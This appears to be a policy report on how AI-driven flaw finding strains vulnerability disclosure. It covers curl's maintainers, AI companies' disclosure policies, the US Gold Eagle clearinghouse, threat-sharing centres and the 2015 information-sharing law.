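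A permanent coordinator could not have hidden the Linux changes, but it could have kept a list of the cloud providers and operating system developers that needed a warning. Intel and Google had to draw up that list themselves, and it included competitors and customers. A centre would probably not keep the secret any longer in such cases, so the better argument for one is that it might warn the right people.

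### What AI did to curl

Most flaws affect only one project, and whoever finds such a flaw needs only someone at that project with time to answer. A small team maintains curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has kept an unusually full public record of how AI affected the team's workload.

During 2025 the curl project received a growing number of worthless AI-written reports from people seeking bounties. It stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site that hosts code. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and the project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards.

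By then the false reports had nearly stopped, but the good ones that replaced them were harder to cope with. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. About 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI, so the team still had to read six or seven reports to find one. Finders using similar tools also sent detailed duplicates of each other's work. Developers from Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and some two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

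By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Somebody has to verify each report and judge how serious the flaw is. If the flaw is real, they also write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code and draft an advisory. Stenberg was spending nearly all day on these reports, on top of a working week that was already 50 hours or more, and his wife had begun to worry.

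In July the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Customers with paid support contracts were exempt, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), but no company bought a contract to keep its access. The CVE programme, which lets curl assign its own identifiers, objected that its rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg replied that the body above curl in the programme could make any emergency assignments. He reported in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that none had been needed and that the maintainers came back rested.

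The project was also lucky with the timing. On 15 September, six weeks after reporting resumed, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely because many conditions have to be met at once. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had arrived on 1 July, nobody would have read it for a month.

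Since 26 October the curl project has asked finders to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and it keeps only more serious ones private. More than 90% of submissions fall below the threshold for private handling. In *Scrutinize our assessments* Stenberg invites outsiders to help judge the reports and improve the patches. Public reports also let companies that build curl into their products see fixes coming, but they give attackers a slightly longer window before users have the fix. Stenberg accepts that risk because the flaws are minor and the team was close to its limit. The project did not need a central body's approval for the change, which is a real advantage of the decentralised system, but a project with enough staff would probably not have chosen it.

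The number of reports may yet fall. A developer from the HAProxy project, commenting on Stenberg's April post, thought that AI was clearing out a backlog of old mistakes and that fewer reports would follow. In October, Stenberg expected no decrease for several months.

### When the finder is an AI company

AI companies now send many of these reports themselves. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about one in eight of those reported, though some of the reports were only days old. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic says human checking is the step that limits how many it can report.

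Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details, for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. Outsiders can therefore partly monitor an organisation that finds flaws without a central body inspecting its files.

*Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline, the same as Project Zero's, for reports Anthropic makes before 2027. From 1 January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more. Anthropic undertakes to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, and to include a candidate patch where it has one. If nobody replies within 15 days, Anthropic aims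 to bring in an outside coordinator, so this decentralised policy still relies on central coordination as a fallback.

Shorter deadlines make sense if other people's models will soon find the same flaws. But they will speed up repair only where maintainers have time to spare. One in eight reported flaws has been patched so far, so many of the new deadlines could expire with no fix. Agreeing on a pace for reports protects maintainers, but flaws held back for later reporting stay unfixed for longer than 30 days, because the deadline is counted from the day Anthropic reports a flaw. Until then, the maintainer does not know about it.

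OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline. OpenAI usually waits for the vendor's consent before publishing a flaw, though it may publish without consent or turn to a government agency if the vendor does not act or attackers are already using the flaw. This is close to the approach that Google's researchers gave up because vendors took too long. It gives more time to overloaded volunteers, but also to companies that are merely slow.

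A finder can also miss its own deadline. About three weeks after Anthropic opened its public list of findings, the security company VulnCheck noticed that ten findings were still unpublished after their 90-day deadline, and that 168 more would reach theirs within a month. The list now includes details of findings that are past their deadline. In a decentralised system, only outsiders like VulnCheck can hold finders to the deadlines they set themselves.

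Maintainers want different things from these companies. In the time it took Anthropic to check and report one Firefox flaw, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which has paid developers, asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking it first. The curl team volunteered for Anthropic's free scanning service and on 5 November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

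The outside firms' 94% and curl's 11% cover different findings, and curl has recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. But the two groups also judge by different standards. The firms count a flaw as real even when it lies in code that attackers can't normally reach, while curl's maintainers ask whether it could hurt anyone who uses the program, a question that only people who know the program well can answer.

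### The case for leaving disclosure decentralised

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, relies heavily on this kind of local knowledge in the case it made in June 2026, after a presidential order proposed a federal clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities. The group argues that people who run a system know what depends on it and can develop a patch without breaking something else. They also lose money and customers if attackers get in, so they don't need orders to act. Many of them can work in parallel, each with several models, while shared norms and published guidance keep coordination easy. The group expects a government body to be slower, prone to groupthink and open to capture by the firms it deals with, and it points to the poor record of automated threat sharing in the United States.

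Its main example is Project Glasswing, whose members used Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws in their own code and patched them without sending the details through a government office. This is good evidence that well-equipped organisations can look after their own systems, but weaker evidence for decentralisation, because one company chose who could take part. The group itself thinks this "club governance" has to change. Independent researchers also depend on the AI companies. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for researchers, points out in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) that a handful of providers set the filters on security questions, and that none of the bills protects authorised researchers whom a model refuses to help.

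The argument from incentives holds for a company that repairs its own product, as Project Zero's figures suggest. It is much less convincing for open-source software, where one group does the repairs and another benefits. Companies all over the world use curl, but not one paid for support in response to a month in which nobody would read vulnerability reports. Stenberg concluded that they were not worried. Varian's model suggests instead that each company was content to let another pay.

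Parallel work has a limit too. A thousand finders can search curl at once, but all their reports go to the same few maintainers, who also hold the local knowledge. More searching then adds to the maintainers' backlog, and a deadline cannot reduce it.

None of this shows that a central clearinghouse would help. It could merge duplicate reports and save curl's maintainers some reading, but its staff would struggle to tell the five vulnerabilities in Anthropic's email from the 36 ordinary bugs. Somebody would also still have to write the patches. In May, Stenberg asked the companies that use curl to fund more developers, but he did not expect to get much.

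## A central clearinghouse for reports: Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the United States government opened Gold Eagle, a central clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. It is the main live test of whether one body can collect and sort reports from many finders and get the flaws fixed sooner than finders and vendors would on their own. The government has released little about how it operates and nothing about its performance, so for now the best evidence is its powers, its funding and the process it is supposed to follow.

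### The order and the launch

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. A separate part of the order covers early government access to frontier models.

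The clearinghouse is meant to "deconflict" scanning, which means keeping two teams from unknowingly searching the same code. It also has to find and validate flaws itself, and to coordinate and prioritise both repairs and the distribution of patches.

An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot appropriate money. The order makes collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators voluntary, and everything in it depends on available funds. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse, which left it unclear who would pay.

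Gold Eagle launched on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. The White House (2026) announced that it used "existing authorities and resources" and had already begun to collect and prioritise flaws. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury hosts it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and that department's agency CISA. Open-source projects and infrastructure companies are taking part, but the administration did not name them. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had said it would join.

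### How a report moves through it

Gold Eagle is built on an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). VINCE is a website where a finder, the affected vendors and a coordinator can privately discuss an unfixed flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which adopted the 45-day deadline in 2000, developed VINCE, and CISA sponsors it.

VINCE was built for people who find flaws one at a time. On the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the finder names the product and version, describes the flaw in up to 20,000 characters and explains what an attacker would need. The finder may also attach one file of up to 10 megabytes. One form can cover several flaws only if they affect the same product, so Anthropic's reports to 680 open-source projects would have taken at least 680 submissions.

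*Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), from the Open Charge Alliance, an industry group for electric-vehicle charging, includes April 2026 slides on how CISA handled reports before Gold Eagle existed. An analyst searched CVE records, old cases and earlier publications to see whether the flaw was new, then opened a case and put the finder in touch with the vendor. The vendor checked whether the flaw was real, and a laboratory assessed its technical impact if necessary. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency then works with the vendor on a patch, allows users time to install it and publishes an advisory with a CVE identifier.

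Gold Eagle adds a stage before the usual disclosure process. CISA described it on 14 August as software that takes in AI-enabled reports on a large scale, validates them and removes duplicates. A report that passes these checks and meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, and the usual process takes over (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE directly, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

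The main change is that someone other than the vendor is supposed to check the report first. Software can do part of this work. If the finder supplies a program that triggers the flaw, software can run it against the stated version to check whether the flaw appears. If two reports describe the same crash in different words, software can test whether one patch stops both. Deciding whether the flaw could hurt anyone is much harder, as curl's maintainers found with the 45 claimed vulnerabilities that Anthropic emailed them.

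Officials have been inconsistent about where reports should be submitted. At the launch they presented VINCE as the place where anyone could report a flaw to Gold Eagle. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, CERT's parent body, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE would take in AI-scale reporting and use AI to rank it for CERT's analysts. In CISA's August account, Gold Eagle is an additional channel that feeds VINCE. A finder with 300 flaws to report needs to know where to send them, even if the distinction may mean little to the engineers.

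### What it cannot order anyone to do

Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary. Vendors do not have to fix the flaws reported to them, and users such as hospitals do not have to install the fixes. CISA can issue binding directives, but these apply to federal civilian agencies and generally not to private companies. On 14 July, the day Gold Eagle launched, CISA listed several flaws that attackers were already using. *Policy Pulse* reported that agencies had three days to deal with those in SonicWall's remote-access products and Microsoft SharePoint, and two weeks for one in a Microsoft login service. A private company using SharePoint did not have to meet the deadline.

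CISA has one way to press a slow vendor, which is to publish the flaw. If the vendor does not answer or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to make contact, whether or not a patch exists. Private finders also threaten to publish, usually with a longer deadline. A company that ignores independent researchers may answer a federal agency more quickly, but a message from the agency does not help a volunteer who has no time to write the patch.

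### What a single centre could add

The first reason for a central clearinghouse is the volume of reports. *Policy Pulse* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted roughly 1,500 high-severity or critical CVEs disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches.

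Some of that searching is wasted because many teams examine the same well-known programs while nobody looks at an obscure library that a water company depends on. The administration hopes to spread the searchers over a wider range of software. Katie Moussouris co-authored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and founded Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling vulnerabilities. In Luta's *Gold Eagle*, she objects that a clearinghouse can coordinate only its own participants. Researchers outside it will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers.

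The clearinghouse can prevent a duplicate only if both searchers take part, which strengthens her objection. If participants look in the same places as everyone else and do half of all the searching, it can prevent only about a quarter of the duplicates, and if they do a fifth, only 4%. Moussouris expects a more modest gain, in which participants waste less computing power on the same targets and federal agencies stop duplicating one another's scans.

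The *HoF-Bench* tests showed that different models find different flaws, so eliminating all duplicate scanning would also be a mistake. A sensible clearinghouse would have several models search an important program, even though many of their findings would overlap, but would avoid running the same model on it repeatedly.

Common priorities are a more promising benefit. The government has information about foreign spies and criminal gangs that a maintainer cannot get, such as which industries they are targeting. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization", because organisations cannot repair everything at once. Moussouris replies that no central body can set one order of repairs that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. By her count, at least two of the four criteria in CISA's directive on priorities depend on the organisation applying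 them.

Dividing the work can accommodate both points. A centre can establish once whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can automate the attack, because those facts are the same for everyone. Only the hospital knows whether the affected server controls an infusion pump or the canteen menu. A clearinghouse that published the common facts quickly would help all three organisations without ranking their repairs. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it is "a really important role for the government".

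A single contact point would be most useful to people with few contacts of their own. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, argues in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that small towns and local utilities lack the resources to identify new flaws and respond to them alone. A clearinghouse could also tell them about patches that other users have written for versions of a program its maintainers no longer support. When a flaw affects many vendors, somebody has to know whom to warn. Intel and Google had to work that out themselves with Spectre and Meltdown.

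So far, however, the number of contact points has grown. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat each started a coordination scheme at about the same time as Gold Eagle, and California announced its own AI cyber defence programme in August. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, doubts that the country needed a separate clearinghouse when the government could have given more resources to existing ones. Lorenc expects finders to need a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order.

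The older reporting system is also splitting in two. The CERT Coordination Center announced that CISA would launch a new platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September, and that after 17 November anyone wanting CISA to act on a report would have to use it. The original VINCE continues under Carnegie Mellon. A finder who wants a coordinator's help now has to choose between the two platforms, and Gold Eagle has its own channel for bulk reports.

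### Whether it shortens the queue

Moussouris's central objection is that finding flaws "was never the bottleneck". In her view, repairs are held up by each organisation's process for investigating a report, passing it to the right person and getting a fix out. She cites CISA itself, whose keys to Amazon's cloud service sat in a public code repository for six months, as an example of what happens when nobody has set out how to route and escalate a report.

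She also points to Anthropic's public figures, which then showed 97 patches for nearly 1,600 valid flaws. By November the patched share had roughly doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The two counts may use slightly different definitions of a reported flaw, but the difference between them is too large for that to change the conclusion.

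CyberScoop's *Found fast, fixed slow*, a commentary written from the perspective of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, goes further and warns that a national body focused on scanning would be a "backlog generator", finding more flaws without getting them fixed. HackerOne has a financial interest in this argument because it sells the triage that the commentary recommends, but it also has more than a decade of experience running disclosure programmes. The warning is also consistent with the experience of curl's maintainers.

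Filtering reports can still relieve a bottleneck in repair, because the same people often do both jobs. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours a week for security and spends two hours reading each report and ten hours fixing each real flaw. At curl's rate of six or seven reports per real flaw, each flaw takes about 23 hours, so the maintainer can fix about 1.7 a week. A perfect filter would cut that to 12 hours, and the maintainer could fix about 3.3 a week, nearly twice as many, without anyone else writing patches.

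Now suppose two real flaws arrive each week before the clearinghouse starts, so the backlog grows by about one flaw a month. If the clearinghouse then filters the reports perfectly but its own scanning doubles the real flaws to four a week, the backlog grows faster, by nearly three a month. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Gold Eagle's effect on a project depends on how much it filters out compared with how much it finds.

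Opinions differ on how much filtering reports still need. Lorenc thinks the concern about validation is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real findings from nonsense. By March, curl had nearly stopped receiving nonsense, but most reports still did not describe a vulnerability. One reason, according to the commentary from HackerOne's side, is that human reviewers often disagree with an AI's severity ratings, because the model lacks information about how people use the program and what attacks its maintainers worry about. A central reviewer would have much the same difficulty judging severity.

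The administration's best answer to the bottleneck objection is that Gold Eagle is supposed to fix flaws as well as collect reports. A senior White House official said at the launch that a team of engineers from industry and government was working to "triage, prioritize, and fix" what came in. If those engineers write good patches, maintainers will have less work. But CISA's August description of the software covers only intake, validation and the removal of duplicates, and nobody in government seems to have disclosed how many engineers are involved or whose code they have repaired. At the launch, officials were still building a way to send details of flaws to the people who needed them without leaking them.

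HackerOne also wants the clearinghouse to use software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a coordinator with those lists can look up every product that contains it and warn the vendors. Few individual finders could do this, and it is likely to be one of the tasks where a central body saves the most time, provided vendors keep their lists accurate and agree to share them.

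### Scale, money and the Treasury's role

Most finders will continue to go to the vendor or maintainer first. Lorenc does not think anyone will regard Gold Eagle as the first place to report a flaw, though they may turn to it for one that "needs national coordination". Cybersecurity Dive considers this a weakness, since the clearinghouse will receive only a fraction of the flaws it hopes to analyse. This division of labour would still be sensible if Gold Eagle received the reports that benefit most from coordination. If it received only reports about widely shared libraries, where a coordinator saves the most time, it could provide much of the possible benefit while handling few reports.

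Moussouris says that CERT lacks the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and reports could wait weeks or months for review, which might cancel out any time the centre saves. Automation helps only with the early steps, because an analyst then has to find the right people at each vendor and keep them talking. She advises starting small and building capacity deliberately.

The choice of the Treasury as lead agency has drawn the sharpest criticism. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which gave the Treasury a reason to be involved. But Moussouris argues that coordination depends on trust, which finders, maintainers and vendors have built with CERT and CISA over decades, and that the Treasury has neither those relationships nor a coordinating mission. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, adds that Congress gave this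 job to CISA. He wants the government to restaff CISA and rebuild its links with infrastructure operators, which the administration had frozen or let lapse. He also thinks the private sector is doing well and the government doesn't need to step in.

CISA runs the disclosure cases, so a maintainer may never deal with the Treasury. This weakens the complaint about trust, but not the one about money. The Treasury is responsible for the programme but made no specific budget request for it, and much of the daily work falls to analysts at an agency that has lost staff and a university centre that was already understaffed.

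### Why a bank might keep quiet

Large banks have strong models and strong reasons to use them on their own systems, so they should be among Gold Eagle's best contributors. But Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that giving flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A report is a dated record that the bank knew of a weakness. If an intruder uses the same weakness two months later, a customer's lawyer will ask what the bank did in the meantime.

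The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main legal protection for companies that share information about threats and defensive measures. It provides liability and antitrust protection, confidentiality and some protection from regulatory enforcement. In its alert, Wiley Rein nevertheless advises companies to consider whether taking part in Gold Eagle qualifies and, if they are unsure, to ask their lawyers about other protections, such as contract terms.

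The legal protection was also temporary. In February 2026 Congress had extended the act only to the end of September, while the administration wanted a ten-year extension. The senior White House official told reporters in July that without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Extensions of a few months are too short for a bank deciding whether to share details of its own weaknesses, because it will want protection that lasts at least as long as a lawsuit.

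Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, thinks companies will hesitate most to report flaws that have no fix yet, which are the flaws a clearinghouse most needs early reports of. He would amend the law to give legal protection to companies that report themselves in good faith. VINCE partly avoids this problem by accepting anonymous reports from accounts whose names and email addresses do not identify the user. Anonymity works well enough for a flaw in a product that thousands of companies use, but it is nearly useless for a flaw in a bank's own payment system, because the description would identify the bank.

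Even with perfect legal protection, a bank could free-ride on other members' reports, as firms do in the economic models of information sharing. As far as its published terms show, Gold Eagle can neither pay members for reports nor penalise them for not reporting. It therefore depends on members that expect reporting to be worth the effort, either because it will earn them a reputation for helpfulness or because it will get software they rely on fixed sooner.

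### The record up to December 2026

The government appears to have published no figures on how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were duplicates, how many cases it opened or how long repairs took. The White House's statement that intake had begun is still the main public evidence of activity. Moussouris and the HackerOne commentary both called for such figures over the summer. Moussouris also wanted the government to record repair rates and patching times before the programme started, because without a baseline "nobody will know if it helped".

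Even with figures, comparing Gold Eagle fairly with direct disclosure would take some care. If it mainly receives flaws that affect dozens of vendors, its repairs will take longer on average than those a finder arranges with one company, however good its staff are. The delay it adds, between receiving a report and telling the vendor, is easy to measure. To measure the time it saves, the government would have to compare similar flaws, perhaps by choosing at random which borderline reports go through the clearinghouse and which go directly to vendors.

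On 4 October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. It is called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it does not include CISA. CISA opens Gold Eagle's cases and knows the vendors, many of which the task force was meant to deal with. The announcement did not necessarily change anything for a report already in VINCE, but it gave companies another office to deal with and less reason to assume that CISA would speak for the government.

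In late November the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, took systems offline after a hack. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*, reports that FinCEN had not disclosed what information the attackers might have accessed. FinCEN is a separate bureau, and the hack does not imply that anyone obtained Gold Eagle's reports, but it is unlikely to reassure vendors that already doubted whether the Treasury was suited to lead.

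Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports that the White House was by then reorganising its structure for cyber operations and policy after a leadership shake-up. The executive order still requires the Treasury to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA about the clearinghouse. The reorganisation could settle which of them is responsible for the clearinghouse's results, or add another office to consult.

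## Sharing information about threats and AI capabilities

Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws, but the 2015 law whose protection its members want has mostly covered warnings that companies share about attacks. Almost anyone can use a report of an attack, whereas only the vendor can act on most reports of flaws. An attack report might contain the internet address an intruder's commands came from, or the fingerprint of a malicious file, and any company can block that address or search its own machines for that file. These details, called indicators, soon become outdated because attackers rent new servers and alter their files. Someone who stole a collection of them would mostly learn which of the attackers' tools defenders had already spotted.

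Governments and companies also need to know what AI models can do. A developer might discover that its unreleased model can break into a well-run network without help. Nobody can patch this capability as they would a software flaw, but the developer can restrict the model or delay its release. If someone tells other organisations about the capability, they can use that time to strengthen their defences.

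### How the sector centres work

Much of the organised sharing in the United States happens through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A 1998 presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set one up, and banks, electricity companies, hospitals and technology firms all have one. Most are non-profits funded by members' annual fees, with larger companies usually paying more.

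Suppose a bank finds malicious software on a cashier's computer. Its security team sends the centre the file's fingerprint and the address the file was contacting. The centre's analysts remove the bank's name, compare the report with others and send a warning to the members. The warning carries a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how far recipients may pass it on. A red warning is only for the individuals who received it. An amber one may go to their organisations and clients who need to know, a green one to the wider community, and a clear one to anyone.

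Members of an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) face the same attackers, so a warning is likely to be relevant to them. They often know each other, and a member who leaks a warning risks being shut out. Fees pay for the analysts, but they deter organisations with the least to spend and don't stop a member from reading everything and contributing nothing. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves US state and local governments, was free while federal money supported it and began charging in late 2025 when that money ended.

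The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, it assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that seven months later Nick Andersen of CISA could describe only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. The technology industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* for using existing centres. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in that approach, but a hospital attacked by an AI agent needs much the same warnings as one attacked by a person, and hospitals already have a centre that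 sends them.

### Automated sharing and its figures

The federal government also tried a larger and faster way to share threat information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a system to receive this information from companies. In 2016 the department's cyber agency launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service through which computers exchange threat indicators directly. AIS has one collection of indicators for federal agencies, one for all participants, and one for companies that sign a further agreement.

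The argument for automating the sharing of attackers' addresses is that it is faster. If attackers keep an address for three days on average (an invented figure) and are equally likely to drop it at any moment, about 99% of addresses are still in use an hour after discovery, but only about half after two days. The list therefore loses about half its value if an analyst spends two days writing a careful explanation before sharing it.

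The Internet Governance Project treats Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) as proof that central sharing doesn't work. The project's figures match those in a 2025 audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, which gives a fuller series of figures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
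|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, to 18 federal and 87 other participants. Most of the fall came in 2021, and the number rose slightly in 2024. The count probably understates how many organisations AIS reaches, since an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) can join and may forward what it receives to all its members.

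In 2024, one contributor supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) and 83% of those in the federal collection. That contributor is a cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and passes on what its customers report, so the indicators came from many organisations through one connection. AIS's dependence on that connection is still a weakness. In 2022, a federal partner that had been supplying about nine million indicators stopped, and the year's total fell by 92%.

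Poor-quality information may explain some of the departures. An earlier review covered 2019 and 2020, when participation was near its peak. According to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, it found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". When an address arrives with no explanation, blocking it might cut off a legitimate business that uses the same server, and checking it by hand takes the time that automation was supposed to save.

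The inspector general also blames CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. Of the 135 participants the auditors approached, ten gave their views. Those ten said AIS was useful, but people who have stopped paying attention to a service seldom answer questions about it. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which in 2024 came to roughly $114,000 a year per participant.

In the table, the number of federal agencies taking part in AIS fell from 52 to 18, the same 65% drop as among other participants, even though a White House memorandum of January 2016 said that agencies should take part. Legal risk and commercial rivalry can hardly explain this, because agencies had little reason to fear a lawsuit over sharing and don't compete with each other for customers. Apparently many agencies did not find AIS worth the trouble of staying connected.

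This is evidence against the design of AIS more than against pooling information. An ISAC also collects reports in one place, and companies pay to belong to one, presumably because its analysts know their industry and can say which warnings matter. But the Internet Governance Project is right that a federal server and legal protection did not produce much sharing by themselves. A free service that does not require its users to contribute depends on those who choose to, as economic models of free-riding predict.

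CISA plans to fold AIS into a broader platform with more context and some measures of quality, which might fix the design. Counts of shared indicators, like those in the table, won't show whether it does, because indicators protect no one unless someone acts on them. The audit reports no figure for attacks that AIS helped to stop.

### A law on short extensions

The 2015 Act first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*. The Act then lapsed again until President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February. When that renewal ran out in September, a stopgap extended the protections to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). On 8 December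 the House introduced a spending bill that would extend them again, to 19 March 2027, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

Like the administration, 35 industry groups want a long renewal, with the protections running through 2035. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul insists on adding a provision about speech to any long renewal. A longer renewal may become easier in 2027, when Paul is due to give up the chair as Democrats take control of the Senate.

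The Internet Governance Project questions whether companies need the protection, calling the legal roadblocks "a myth". It points out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have held for over two decades that legitimate sharing about cyber threats does not break competition law. Their position addresses much of the antitrust worry, but not the worry about lawsuits and regulators that may keep banks away from Gold Eagle.

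The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues, by contrast, that the administration's plans for AI security rely on the voluntary cooperation the Act makes possible. The industry groups agree, but their support is weak evidence that the Act is needed. Legal protection has no drawbacks for them, so they would presumably want it even if they could manage without it.

AIS also provides a little evidence about the effect of the Act's protection. The Act was in force throughout the years in the table, yet participation grew and then collapsed, so protection alone is not enough to keep participants sharing. The six-week lapse in 2025 is a poor test of whether they would share without it, because companies had good reason to expect a renewal, and Congress did make the renewal retroactive. Protection probably matters little to a company that passes on an attacker's address, but a good deal to one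 that has to describe its own breach.

### Warning people about what a model can do

The sharing described so far starts with an attack. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system, loosely based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, that would give warning earlier, when somebody discovers that a model could help an attacker.

In their scheme, the finder, who might be the company that built the model or an independent researcher, reports to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator picks out the reports that matter and sends them to "defenders". These are mainly federal agencies, organised into working groups that each cover one kind of risk under a lead agency. AI companies and cloud providers also have a part. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes public. In one example,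 a developer finds before release that its model is good at hacking, and the government and the developer use the model to protect critical infrastructure first. Finders could still warn others directly, because the coordinator is meant to guarantee a minimum of sharing.

A software flaw is harmless once everyone has installed a patch, but a dangerous AI capability spreads as other developers catch up. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI found, a warning on release day gives defenders about that long to prepare. A warning sent two months earlier, after the first internal tests, gives them six to nine months. The coordinator can't extend this period by asking for secrecy, because rival developers are not party to the agreement.

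It is also harder to say what finders should report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. If the duty to report is vague, companies afraid of punishment for silence may flood the coordinator with reports, while others may keep quiet because they aren't sure the legal protection covers what they have found. The proposal therefore asks the federal standards agency NIST, or an outside body, to develop a common scale for ranking reports.

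Part of this system existed in 2024, when an executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the Commerce Department. But the Federation of American Scientists noted that the bureau receiving the results had no instruction to coordinate a response, too few resources to do so, and limited channels to the rest of the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

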